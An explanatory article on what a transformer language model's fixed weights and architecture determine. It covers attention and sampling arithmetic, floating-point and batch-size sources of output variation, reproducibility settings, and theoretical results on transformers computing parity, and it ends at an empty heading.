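# What a Language Model's Fixed Weights and Architecture Determine About Its Behaviour

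## How fixed weights turn text into next-token probabilities

A language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and gives a probability to every possible next piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude produce an answer by running such a program many times, adding one short piece of text each time. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network introduced in 2017. A trained transformer consists of an architecture, which is the fixed sequence of operations that engineers choose before training, and weights, or parameters, which are the numbers those operations use. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights in small steps over a very large body of text so that the model gives higher probability to the words that actually came next. The weights no longer change once training ends, so GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, uses the same 175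 billion weights for every prompt.

Weights and architecture together fully specify what a network does with any input, as Atkinson (2024) notes in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*. Anyone who has both can compute the model's response to a given prompt, but may not be able to predict its responses to untried prompts by inspecting the weights. Much of interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, aims to make such predictions easier.

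### From text to vectors

A transformer works on numbers, so a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with an ID number. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) illustrates the choice of unit with the sentence "My grandma makes the best apple pie." Splitting it into single characters would give 36 tokens, and longer texts would become very long sequences. Splitting it into whole words would give seven, but the vocabulary would have to be huge and could not cover new words. Current models use a mix of common words, frequent fragments such as "ing" and "pre", and single characters as a fallback. The tokenizer is separate from the weights and is fixed before the network's training starts.

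The model then uses each ID to look up one vector in the embedding matrix, a table with one vector per token in the vocabulary. It usually adds a second vector for the token's position in the sequence. These position vectors are weights if the model learned them in training, or part of the architecture if a formula generates them. The prompt determines only which stored vectors the model uses and in what order.

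### Inside a layer

The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information between token positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes each position separately. Each part computes a new vector and adds it to the one already there. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running total at each position the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the starting vector plus the outputs of all the attention and MLP parts so far. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) regard this sum as central to work on model internals because it splits the calculation into contributions from individual components.

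An attention layer consists of several attention heads that operate in parallel. Each head has four weight matrices: W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. Write x_t for the vector at position t. The head computes a query q_t = W_Q x_t for that position, and a key k_s = W_K x_s and a value v_s = W_V x_s for every position s up to and including t. The dot product of a query and a key gives a score for that pair of positions. The head turns the scores into positive shares that sum to one:

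a_ts = exp(q_t · k_s / √d) / Σ_u exp(q_t · k_u / √d), with u running from 1 to t

Here d is the number of entries in the query vector. The head then multiplies each value by its share, sums the results, and adds W_O (Σ_s a_ts v_s) to the residual stream at position t, so positions with larger shares generally contribute more. Only the four matrices W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O are weights. The queries, keys, values and shares are activations, which are intermediate numbers that the model computes anew for each prompt. (Many authors call the shares "attention weights", a confusing name because the shares are not stored.) The causal mask, the rule that a position draws only on itself and earlier positions, is part of the architecture. W_Q and W_K affect the scores only through their product, and W_V and W_O affect the output only through theirs, so researchers often study the two products.

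The MLP computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂ from the vector h at one position, where σ is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of σ(W₁h + b₁) is the activation of one hidden unit, or neuron, and a typical MLP has about four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are fixed weights, but the activations depend on h, and therefore on the prompt.

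The model normalises the vector before each of these parts, and once more before the last step. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then scales and shifts the result using learned weights. The mean and standard deviation depend on the input. Elhage and colleagues fold most of this step into the neighbouring matrices, but a scale factor that changes with the input remains, which makes it hard to work out exact effects from the weights alone.

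Newer models change the details. Barez and colleagues mention Llama 3, in which groups of heads share keys and values, and DeepSeek-V3, whose "mixture of experts" layers send each token through a few of many MLPs. In DeepSeek-V3, the input therefore affects which stored matrices are used, but it doesn't change their contents.

### From the final vector to probabilities

After the last layer, the vector at the final position has to yield one number for each token in the vocabulary. The unembedding matrix holds a row of weights for each token, and the token's score, its logit, is the dot product of that row with the final vector. A softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

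p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose a model has only three tokens, A, B and C, and uses two-dimensional vectors. If the final vector is (1, 2) and the unembedding rows are (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (1, 1) for C, the logits are 1, 2 and 3. Their exponentials are about 2.72, 7.39 and 20.09, which sum to 30.19, so the probabilities are about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. A forward pass is one complete calculation from a sequence of tokens to next-token probabilities.

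Whoever runs the model can sharpen or flatten the probability distribution by setting the temperature, a number T that is not one of the weights and that divides every logit before the softmax. At T = 0.5, logits of 1, 2 and 3 become 2, 4 and 6, and the probabilities are about 0.02, 0.12 and 0.87. At T = 2, the probabilities are about 0.19, 0.31 and 0.51. Temperature doesn't change how the tokens rank by probability.

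### Why the same weights respond differently to different prompts

The vector (1, 2) depends on the prompt. We can see how by filling in the rest of the three-token model as simply as possible. Its embeddings equal its unembedding rows, and it has one attention head but no MLP, normalisation or position vectors. The head's query and key matrices are zero, so all scores are equal and every permitted position gets the same share of attention. Together, W_V and W_O turn a vector (a, b) into (0, 4b).

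For the prompt "B A", the head averages (0, 1) and (1, 0) to get (0.5, 0.5), and adds (0, 2) to the vector for A. The sum is (1, 2), which gives the probabilities above. For the prompt "A A", the average is (1, 0), the head adds nothing, and the final vector stays at (1, 0). The logits are 1, 0 and 1, which gives probabilities of about 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42. The weights and the last token are the same for both prompts, but C goes from clearly the most likely next token to tied for most likely. In a real model, too, the shares change with the prompt in every head of every layer, so instructions or examples early in a prompt can alter almost everything that happens later.

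There is an exact way to restate this dependence as a change of weights. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, show that a forward pass with some context gives the same result as a forward pass without it, if one makes a small change to the MLP's weights. The core of the algebra is short. Suppose the context changes the vector that enters a weight matrix W from a to a′. Then Wa′ = (W + ΔW)a, where

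ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / (aᵀa)

because aᵀa / (aᵀa) = 1. The matrix ΔW has rank one, meaning that it is a single column multiplied by a single row. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the result to a more elaborate block modelled on Google's Gemma, on the condition that no entry of the MLP's hidden vector is exactly zero. Some caution is in order about what this explains. The change is purely notional, it differs from one prompt and token to the next, and the algebra works equally well for a context full of nonsense. It accounts for the possibility of one set of weights acting like many, but it leaves open why useful examples in a prompt produce useful changes.

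### How repeated sampling produces text

The same tokens and weights always give the same logits, apart from rounding differences on real hardware. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, locates the randomness in a separate step after the forward pass, when a token is drawn, and compares the draw to throwing a dart at a line of length one. For the prompt "B A", token A covers the line from 0 to 0.09, B covers it from there to about 0.33, and C covers the rest, so a random number of 0.50 selects C.

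The program appends C to the prompt and runs the model again on "B A C". The three-token model now gives probabilities of about 0.02, 0.26 and 0.72. If the random number had been 0.05, the draw would have produced A, and the next forward pass, on "B A A", would have given 0.16, 0.23 and 0.61. Each draw becomes part of the input to all later passes, so two runs from the same prompt can produce quite different text. Generating T tokens takes T forward passes, and the probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from the tokens before it.

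The rule for choosing each token also shapes the output. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, but tends to produce flat and repetitive text. Sampling from the full distribution can pick implausible tokens, because the softmax gives every token in the vocabulary some probability. In Aboulalaâ's example, implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, so at least one is almost certain to appear within 500 tokens, and everything after it builds on the mistake. Most deployed systems therefore exclude the least probable tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. DeepSeek reports a temperature of 0.6 and a p of 0.95, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose the settings for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A chatbot's output depends on the weights, the prompt,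 the sampling rule and the random draws.

### Determined by the weights, readable from the weights

The weights determine the next-token probabilities for every prompt, so the whole function could in principle be written out as a table, but the table would be far too large to compute. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰, or 10⁵⁰, prompts of exactly ten tokens, and real prompts often have thousands. A machine that ran the model on a trillion prompts per second would need about 3 × 10³⁰ years to cover the ten-token prompts.

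Most of those 10⁵⁰ prompts are gibberish, but in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, an informal note from 2022, Olah came to doubt that even the sensible ones form a manageable set, because natural inputs still vary in far too many independent ways. Olah focuses instead on the weights, which are a finite description of the function, however large. The note compares the weights to a compiled computer program, the architecture to the machine that runs it, and the activations to the contents of the machine's memory. Programmers can work out what compiled programs do without trying every input.

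Weights are hard to interpret for some of the same reasons as compiled programs. An instruction that adds 5 to a memory location means little to someone who does not know what the location holds. Similarly, a weight describes how one activation affects another, so interpreting it requires knowing what both activations stand for. Compiled programs tend to keep one thing in one place, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so we also do not know how to divide a network's memory into parts. The weights of every transformer mathematically determine how it turns text into next-token probabilities, but what we can learn by reading them depends on the question and the methods available.

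### Three kinds of evidence

Some conclusions about a model's behaviour follow from its architecture alone, whatever its weights are. The causal mask prevents a token from affecting predictions at earlier positions. In the three-token model, which has a single layer and no position vectors, the order of the tokens before the last one cannot matter, so "B C A" and "C B A" must give identical next-token probabilities. Such conclusions apply to every input, but because they also hold for any weights, they cannot be used to distinguish a trained model from one with random weights.

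Reading the weights means analysing them without running the model on any input, usually by multiplying matrices together. In the three-token model, the dot products of A's embedding with the three unembedding rows are 1, 0 and 1, so a final A adds these amounts directly to the logits, whatever comes before it. Elhage and colleagues generalise this to "virtual weights", the products of one component's output matrix and a later component's input matrix. These products measure how much of the earlier component's output the later one takes in. The method is limited because the strength of a contribution usually depends on activations, which the matrices do not contain.

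*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) tests how informative such readings are. The researchers used the weights alone to identify neurons and similar units whose output would promote or suppress words for truth or falsity in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They then measured what these units did while the models judged statements true or false. One or two neurons per model accounted for a little over half of the total effect on the verdict. Many other units with equally suggestive labels had no effect or the opposite effect. The weights were more informative about connections between units. How closely a later unit's input weights lined up with a central neuron's output predicted the strength of the measured link between them fairly well (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82), but not whether the link was positive or negative.

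The remaining kind of evidence comes from running the model. The simplest method treats it as a black box and records its outputs on a set of test prompts. Researchers can also record or alter its activations as it runs. Any such result depends on the input distribution, meaning which inputs are considered and how often each occurs. Atkinson points out that these methods can miss behaviour that appears only under rare combinations of conditions, and therefore sees weight-based methods as a complement to them.

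A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the input, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, from the activations at one place in the network. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, those activations contain information about the property, but the network may not use it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, then following up with experiments that intervene on the model.

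The most basic of those experiments is ablation, in which researchers switch off a component and compare the model's output before and after. They can set the component's activation to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on another input, and these methods can give different results. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) treats a result from only one type of intervention as weak evidence, because a side effect of that intervention may have caused it.

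An ablation can overstate or understate the importance of what it removes. If a probe finds a property along one direction in the activations, and deleting that direction harms the model, the harm doesn't show that the model needs the property. *Refit the Probe* (2026) trained new probes on the activations after such deletions and recovered the original accuracy, which was 1.000 in one small transformer. The information was already available in other directions, so the harm came from disturbing one format of it. Conversely, removing an important component can do little damage, because later components seem to make up for the loss. Ahmad and colleagues explain this without assuming that later components change how they work after the ablation. In their experiments, 52 of 81 later units acted as counterweights, which oppose a central neuron's signal in the intact model in proportion to the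 signal's strength. Ablating the signal also removes this opposition, so the output falls by less than the neuron's own contribution.

### Different weights can compute the same function

Weights and architecture determine a model's behaviour, but different weights can produce the same behaviour. An MLP's output is a sum over its hidden units, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Reordering the units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, therefore gives a different list of weights that computes the same function. A layer with 1,000 hidden units has 1,000 factorial orderings, roughly 4 × 10²⁵⁶⁷.

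*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys many more of these symmetries. One can double a ReLU unit's incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones, reorder the attention heads in a layer, or change W_Q and W_K in ways that cancel in their product. Adding the same vector to every unembedding row shifts all logits by the same amount, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. In the three-token model, adding (1, 0) turns the rows into (2, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 1), so the final vector (1, 2) gives logits of 2, 3 and 4 instead of 1, 2 and 3. Other equivalences arise by accident in particular networks. For example, *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) observes that if a ReLU unit is never active on the inputs in question, its outgoing weights can take any value.

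Under certain conditions, two simple tanh networks that compute the same function must have the same weights, up to reordering units and flipping signs. ReLU networks can have further, hidden symmetries, which are other changes to the weights that leave the function the same. No equally simple result covers all ReLU networks.

Networks with different weights can behave identically, which limits what a statement about weights can mean. "Neuron 7 has a large weight" may be false of an equivalent network in which the same neuron is number 912, whereas the product of W_Q and W_K stays the same when changes to the two matrices cancel out. These equivalences also make weights harder to learn from. Atkinson trained a network to identify, from a small image classifier's weights, which one of 1,000 classes the classifier had learned to recognise. After training on 60,000 classifiers, the network included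 the correct class in its ten best guesses 47% of the time. Adding up to 400 copies of each classifier with the neurons reordered raised that to 86%, although every copy behaved exactly like its original.

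## Why one model can answer the same prompt differently

When a chatbot gives two different answers to the same question, the usual reason is that it is set to choose tokens by random sampling. The random draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that turns a starting number, the seed, into a fixed sequence of random-looking numbers. With the same seed, probabilities and sampling rule, the draws select the same tokens every time. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) illustrates this with two separately loaded copies of the small model GPT-2, which produce the same sampled text if they start from the same seed and run under the same conditions. Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draws. Programs can't divide by zero, so they treat this setting as an instruction to use greedy decoding.

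Answers can still vary at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, September 2025) describes a test in which Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large Alibaba model, received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. The model generated 1,000 tokens per answer and produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". No random draw took place, so the model's calculated scores must have differed between runs.

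### Rounding makes the order of addition matter

Computers usually store fractions and very large numbers in floating point, which works like scientific notation with a limited number of digits. In ordinary arithmetic, (a + b) + c always equals a + (b + c), but in floating point it may not. Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of 0.1 + 1e20 − 1e20, where 1e20 is a 1 followed by 20 zeros. The exact sum of 0.1 and 1e20 has 22 digits, but the standard format keeps only about 16, so the computer rounds the sum to 1e20. Subtracting 1e20 then leaves 0. If the computer does the subtraction first, the two large numbers cancel and the answer is 0.1.

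A computer can get different totals for the same short sum depending on the order in which it adds the numbers. Thinking Machines Lab added eight numbers (1, 0.01, 0.00001, 0.0000000001 and their negatives) in 10,000 random orders. The true total is zero, but the computer returned 102 different totals, all very close to zero.

Language models often use BF16, a much coarser 16-bit format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 to that rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first rounds down to 1, and then adding 0.0027 also rounds down to 1. Every dot product in a transformer is a sum of this kind, often with thousands of terms.

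### Batch size changes the order

Rounding explains how two runs could differ, but not why they add the numbers in different orders. The usual explanation is a race between parallel threads. A GPU, the type of chip that runs most language models, divides a long sum among many cores. If each core adds its part to the total as soon as it finishes, using an operation called an atomic add, the order of addition depends on which cores finish first. Yuan and colleagues give a version of this explanation, which Thinking Machines Lab quotes and disputes.

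Atomic adds cause random variation, but a typical forward pass contains none. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, multiplied matrices 50 times with a routine that uses atomic adds. In 15 of 18 combinations of matrix shape and GPU, they got 50 different results. When Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU with the standard routine, every result was identical to the last bit. The forward pass of a whole model also repeats exactly if the server processes the same set of requests together.

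Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, confirmed this for several families of models, using unmodified versions of vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, two common programs for running them. Repeated runs matched bit for bit when the GPU type, software versions, number format, batch size and division of the model among GPUs stayed the same, except for some models with weights compressed to small integers. Cankaya traced the variation in those models to routines that use atomic adds, so the usual explanation is correct for them.

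The cause in the Feynman test was batch size, the number of requests that a server processes together. Mathematically, the result for one request doesn't depend on the others in its batch, but GPU routines divide up their work differently for different batch sizes. A large batch has enough dot products to keep every core busy, so one core can add up all the terms of each. In a small batch, some cores would otherwise be idle, so the routine may split each dot product among several cores and then add their subtotals. Both methods are valid, but they group the terms differently and so round differently.

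Batch size varies with how many other people are using the server. The server's output is a fixed function of all the requests it receives, but each user sees only their own, so the variation looks random to them. Cankaya found that the number of other requests affected the output, but their contents did not. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that changing only the load on SGLang, another program for serving models, changed the answers to 33 of the 1,319 school-level maths problems in the GSM8K test.

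### How a tiny difference changes a whole answer

Most rounding differences don't affect the text, because the most probable token is usually far ahead of the next. They can change it when two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, the same model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% under one setup, but 46.64% and 46.65% under another. Greedy decoding therefore picked "know" in the first run and "have" in the second. The first pair of probabilities corresponds to a logit gap of ln(49.75/43.91), or about 0.125. Neighbouring BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are also 0.125 apart, so a single rounding step in one logit could close the gap.

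Cooper and colleagues measured how often a model's top two tokens are nearly tied. Across 2.6 million token positions, the median gap between the top two logits was between 4 and 19, depending on the model. At about 1% of positions the gap was below 0.1, so the leading token was at most about 1.1 times as probable as the runner-up. Switching to another type of GPU changed the gap by a median of 0.063 in BF16. The runner-up takes the lead when the change favours it and is larger than the gap.

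These figures allow a rough estimate of how often answers diverge. For small gaps, the share of positions with a gap below x is about 0.1x, so about 0.6% of positions have a gap below 0.063. Half of all changes go in the direction that widens the gap, which leaves a flip probability p of about 0.3% per token. The probability of at least one flip in L tokens is

1 − (1 − p)^L

which is about 47% for 200 tokens and 96% for 1,000. Cooper and colleagues' own version of this calculation, which uses the full range of gaps and changes, tends to overestimate the measured rates, typically by a factor of 1.5.

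After a flip, the two runs have different inputs for every later forward pass. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, first one at a time and then on a server handling several at once. Typically, the two outputs matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference. After that, usually few or no tokens matched before the next one. In the Feynman test, the 992 answers that chose "Queens" must have split again at later near-ties, since no single answer appeared more than 78 times.

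### Making answers independent of batch size

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the three transformer operations that involve long sums (normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention) to add each request's numbers in the same order at any batch size. This property is called batch invariance. With the new code, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

The new code was slower. In a speed test with the smaller model Qwen3-8B on one GPU, standard vLLM took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and an improvement to the attention code reduced that to 42 seconds, still about 62% longer than standard vLLM. Within weeks, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reported an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang's own version. The slowdown can also affect other users. Gond and colleagues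 ran 11 requests together on SGLang, and only one needed repeatable output. Because the whole batch had to use the slower code, total output dropped from 931 to 415 tokens per second.

Newer methods avoid most of this slowdown. Xin and colleagues observed that many fast GPU routines already add numbers in a consistent order, and that results vary because the software switches between routines as the batch changes. Their system fixes the choice of routine in advance and takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as standard software, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the built-in deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang. DeepSeek uses batch-invariant routines to both train and run its V4 models, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the overhead as minimal. Elsewhere, batch invariance is often optional. For example, vLLM's *Batch Invariance* documentation describes it as a beta feature that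 users must switch on.

Besides varying the batch size, a server may process a long prompt in one piece or several, or reuse stored results from an earlier prompt with the same beginning. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested whether the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang give identical logits under such changes. With Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM's mode passed every comparison. With Gemma3-4B, every version of both modes had some mismatches, and vLLM's failed all 90 comparisons in which only the division of the prompt changed. Qin and colleagues then built a server with a computer-checked proof that such choices cannot affect the logits, and the server passed all 5,488 of their comparisons.

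### Number formats and types of GPU

Batch-invariant code makes results repeatable on one machine, but researchers often need to reproduce results on another. In June 2025, Yuan and colleagues tested four models with greedy decoding under 12 setups, combining two types of NVIDIA GPU (L40S and A100), two or four GPUs at a time, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. They repeated the tests in three number formats. BF16 has 7 binary digits after the leading digit, FP16 has 10, and FP32, which takes up twice as much memory as either, has 23.

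The table gives standard deviations across the 12 setups for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on two sets of maths problems. This model writes a long chain of thought before answering.

| | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24: accuracy (percentage points) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| AIME'24: length of answer (tokens) | 9,190 | 5,990 | 0 |
| MATH500: accuracy (percentage points) | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
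| MATH500: length of answer (tokens) | 2,774 | 2,090 | 139 |

Accuracy on AIME'24 varied widely partly because it has only 30 problems, so a single answer changes the score by 3.3 points. The MATH500 texts, which are stronger evidence, differed across the setups for more than 90% of problems in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Models that answer without a long chain of thought varied less. For example, the length of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers on AIME'24 in BF16 had a standard deviation of 211 tokens.

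FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Yuan and colleagues therefore proposed LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 but calculates in FP32. It keeps the share of differing answers below 3.4% and uses 34% less memory than full FP32.

Higher precision makes flips rarer but can't rule them out. Cooper and colleagues found that the number of flips falls in proportion to the size of the rounding differences and never reaches zero. Their ReproFuse method, published in September 2026, instead fixes the order of addition in the model's main matrix multiplications. It also avoids tensor cores, the specialised multiplication units in NVIDIA's GPUs, because their internal rounding differs between generations.

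Cooper and colleagues compared three types of GPU (A100, L40S and H100) on 12 combinations of model and test. With standard BF16, 31% to 100% of problems produced different texts on at least two of the GPU types, and the first difference appeared after an average of 65 to 208 tokens. LayerCast reduced the share of problems with different texts to between 0% and 0.51%. With ReproFuse, the matrix multiplications matched bit for bit, and the texts were the same for every problem but one. Cooper and colleagues traced that difference to the attention code on the H100, which they had not rewritten. ReproFuse was also 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than LayerCast, and accuracy was nearly the same with both methods.

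### What must be fixed besides the weights

To reproduce an output exactly, one must specify six things besides the weights and architecture:

- **Tokenizer.** It determines which token IDs the model receives for a given text.
- **Full prompt.** This includes text that the user may not see. The standard template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, and Cooper and colleagues found that test runs lasting past midnight gave different outputs for up to 38% of problems for this reason alone.
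- **Decoding rule.** This covers the temperature, any top-k or top-p limit, and how the program breaks exact ties.
- **Random seed.** Sampling needs one, along with a fixed way of using it. SGLang's developers added a separate seed for each request because the standard sampling function gave different draws in different batches.
- **Numerical precision.** This means the format of the calculations as well as that of the stored weights.
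- **Order of operations.** In practice, one must either record the GPU type and number, the software versions, the batch size and the way the server divided the prompt, or use code that keeps the order the same when these change.

The seed controls deliberate sampling, and the last two items control numerical variation. Rounding can slightly shift the boundaries between tokens on the line from 0 to 1, so two runs with the same seed can select different tokens when a random number falls very close to a boundary. A chatbot running batch-invariant code can still give people different answers, because a new seed produces new draws.

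## What the architecture alone settles: the parity problem and prompt recovery

An architecture can rule out a behaviour or guarantee one, whatever weights training produces. The best-studied limit concerns parity, which means deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. The string 1011 contains three, so the answer is "odd". A simple machine can do this by reading the string from left to right and switching between "even" and "odd" at every 1. A transformer processes all positions in parallel through a fixed number of layers, and researchers have spent several years working out when it can solve parity this way.

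### Why one token has little influence in a long prompt

Flipping any single bit reverses the answer to a parity question, so the output has to depend strongly on every token. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, showed that attention makes this difficult because a head's output is a weighted average. If the head spreads its attention evenly over n tokens, each token has a weight of 1/n, so changing one token changes the head's output only by an amount of order 1/n.

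Uneven attention doesn't escape the problem if the attention scores are bounded. Suppose that every score lies between −A and A. A token gets the largest possible share when its own score is A and all the others are −A, and that share is

e^A / (e^A + (n − 1)e^(−A)) ≤ e^(2A) / (n − 1)

For A = 2, no token can receive more than about 5.5% of a head's attention in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, or 0.055% in a prompt of 100,000.

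Additional layers don't change the rate. After one layer, flipping a bit has changed the vector at its own position by a fixed amount and the vectors at other positions by amounts of order 1/n. In the next layer, the last position gives the large change a weight of order 1/n and averages the many small changes, each already of order 1/n. The total is still of order 1/n, although its constant grows with every layer. Two long strings that differ in one bit therefore produce nearly the same final vector and nearly the same probabilities, even though the correct answer is "odd" for one and "even" for the other. As n grows, the model's confidence falls towards 50%.

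The argument assumes that the number of layers and heads stays fixed as the prompt gets longer, that the weights and position vectors stay bounded (which bounds the scores), and that the operations at each position are Lipschitz, meaning they can magnify a small difference in their input only by a limited factor.

Hahn proved a stronger result for hard attention, a simplified model in which each head takes its output only from the highest-scoring position. Fixing a small fraction of the bits in the right way can control where every head attends, so that the output depends on only a bounded number of the remaining bits. Such a transformer gets parity wrong on some inputs once the string is long enough.

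### Weights that solve parity

With ordinary softmax attention, low confidence is compatible with perfect accuracy. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, wrote down weights for a two-layer transformer that gives the right answer at every length. It works as follows for the string 1011, with a special token at position 0 and the bits at positions 1 to 4:

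1. A head with equal scores averages over all n = 5 positions and obtains k/n, where k is the number of ones. Here it is 3/5.
2. Each position vector contains i/n, where i is the position's number. The MLP compares this with k/n and marks the position where i = k, which is position 3.
3. In the second layer, one head favours odd positions and another favours even positions. The difference between their outputs is positive if the mark is at an odd position. Since 3 is odd, the string has an odd number of ones.

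When n is even, the final logit is 2 tanh(c)/n² for strings with an odd number of 1s and minus that amount for the rest, where the constant c sets how strongly the second-layer heads favour their positions. With c = 1 and n = 1,000, the model gives the correct answer a probability of about 0.5000004. Chiang and Cholak ran the model on strings of up to 1,000 bits and found no errors.

They also showed how to make it confident using layer normalisation, which divides by the standard deviation and so can stretch a tiny difference to a fixed size. No Lipschitz operation could do this. The method works fully only with the original definition of layer normalisation. Practical implementations add a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, so the error still grows with length, though more slowly.

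The construction is also unrealistic in that its position vectors depend on the total length n, which is not available to a causal model at the early positions. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) removes this and several other impractical assumptions but needs two extra layers. However, the new position vectors contain i¹⁰, which at position 10,000 is 10⁴⁰, too large for BF16 or FP32.

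One layer is not enough to compute parity, whatever the weights and however precise the arithmetic. Kozachinskiy and colleagues proved this using average sensitivity, the number of bits whose flipping changes the answer, averaged over all strings. For parity this equals n, the length of the string, because flipping any bit changes the answer. In a one-layer transformer, each head's output at the last position is a ratio of two sums in which each bit contributes a separate term, and the MLP has a fixed size. The answer therefore depends only on the signs of a fixed number of polynomials of fixed degree. A theorem limits the average sensitivity of such a function to about √n, up to logarithmic factors. A majority vote over the bits has average sensitivity of that order, and a single head can compute it.

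For one layer without an MLP, *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) shows that k heads can compute the parity of k bits but not of k + 1. An MLP can make up for missing heads only if it becomes more complex as the input grows. *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity* (2026) proves a version of this for read-outs that are ratios of polynomials, where the number of heads times the degree must grow in proportion to the input length.

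### Circuit classes and numerical precision

Deeper transformers are harder to analyse directly, so theorists compare them with circuits. A circuit is a loop-free network of simple logic gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. A transformer with a fixed number of layers resembles a circuit of fixed depth. In the two classes of circuit that matter here, a gate can have any number of inputs, and the number of gates can grow polynomially with the input length.

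- **AC0** contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates.
- **TC0** also allows majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1.

Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved in the 1980s that parity is not in AC0, but it is in TC0 because majority gates can count. One layer of gates can test whether the string has at least one 1, at least two, and so on. For 1011, the gates output 1, 1, 1 and 0. Adding the odd-numbered outputs and subtracting the even-numbered ones gives 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 = 1, so the number of 1s is odd.

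Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey the limits for transformers that answer without intermediate steps:

| Attention | Bits of precision for n tokens | Everything it can compute lies in |
|---|---|---|
| Hard (one position per head) | Any number | AC0 |
| Softmax | Fixed number | AC0 |
| Softmax | Proportional to log n | TC0 |

Whether the architecture excludes parity therefore depends on the assumed precision. No weights can compute parity at every input length with a fixed number of bits, but the TC0 limit does not rule it out if the number of bits grows like log n.

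The first step of Chiang and Cholak's model shows why, since it has to distinguish k/n from (k + 1)/n. Neighbouring BF16 numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.004 apart, so 700 ones and 701 ones out of 1,000 positions give the same rounded average. FP32 numbers are close enough together to distinguish these averages for up to about 16 million positions. Every number format used in practice has a fixed number of bits, so the AC0 limit strictly applies, but FP32 has enough bits for this kind of counting at the lengths people use.

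Researchers believe that the TC0 limit rules out some problems that computers solve quickly, such as finding out whether two points in a network are connected, but they have not proved it. Kolaitis and Sengupta list as open even the question of whether TC0 contains every problem solvable in polynomial time. *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (Huang and Chen, 2026) lists lower bounds on attention's running time that depend on another unproved conjecture, the Orthogonal Vectors Hypothesis, which concerns how quickly a computer can find two perpendicular vectors in a large collection. The parity results do not depend on that hypothesis.

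### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

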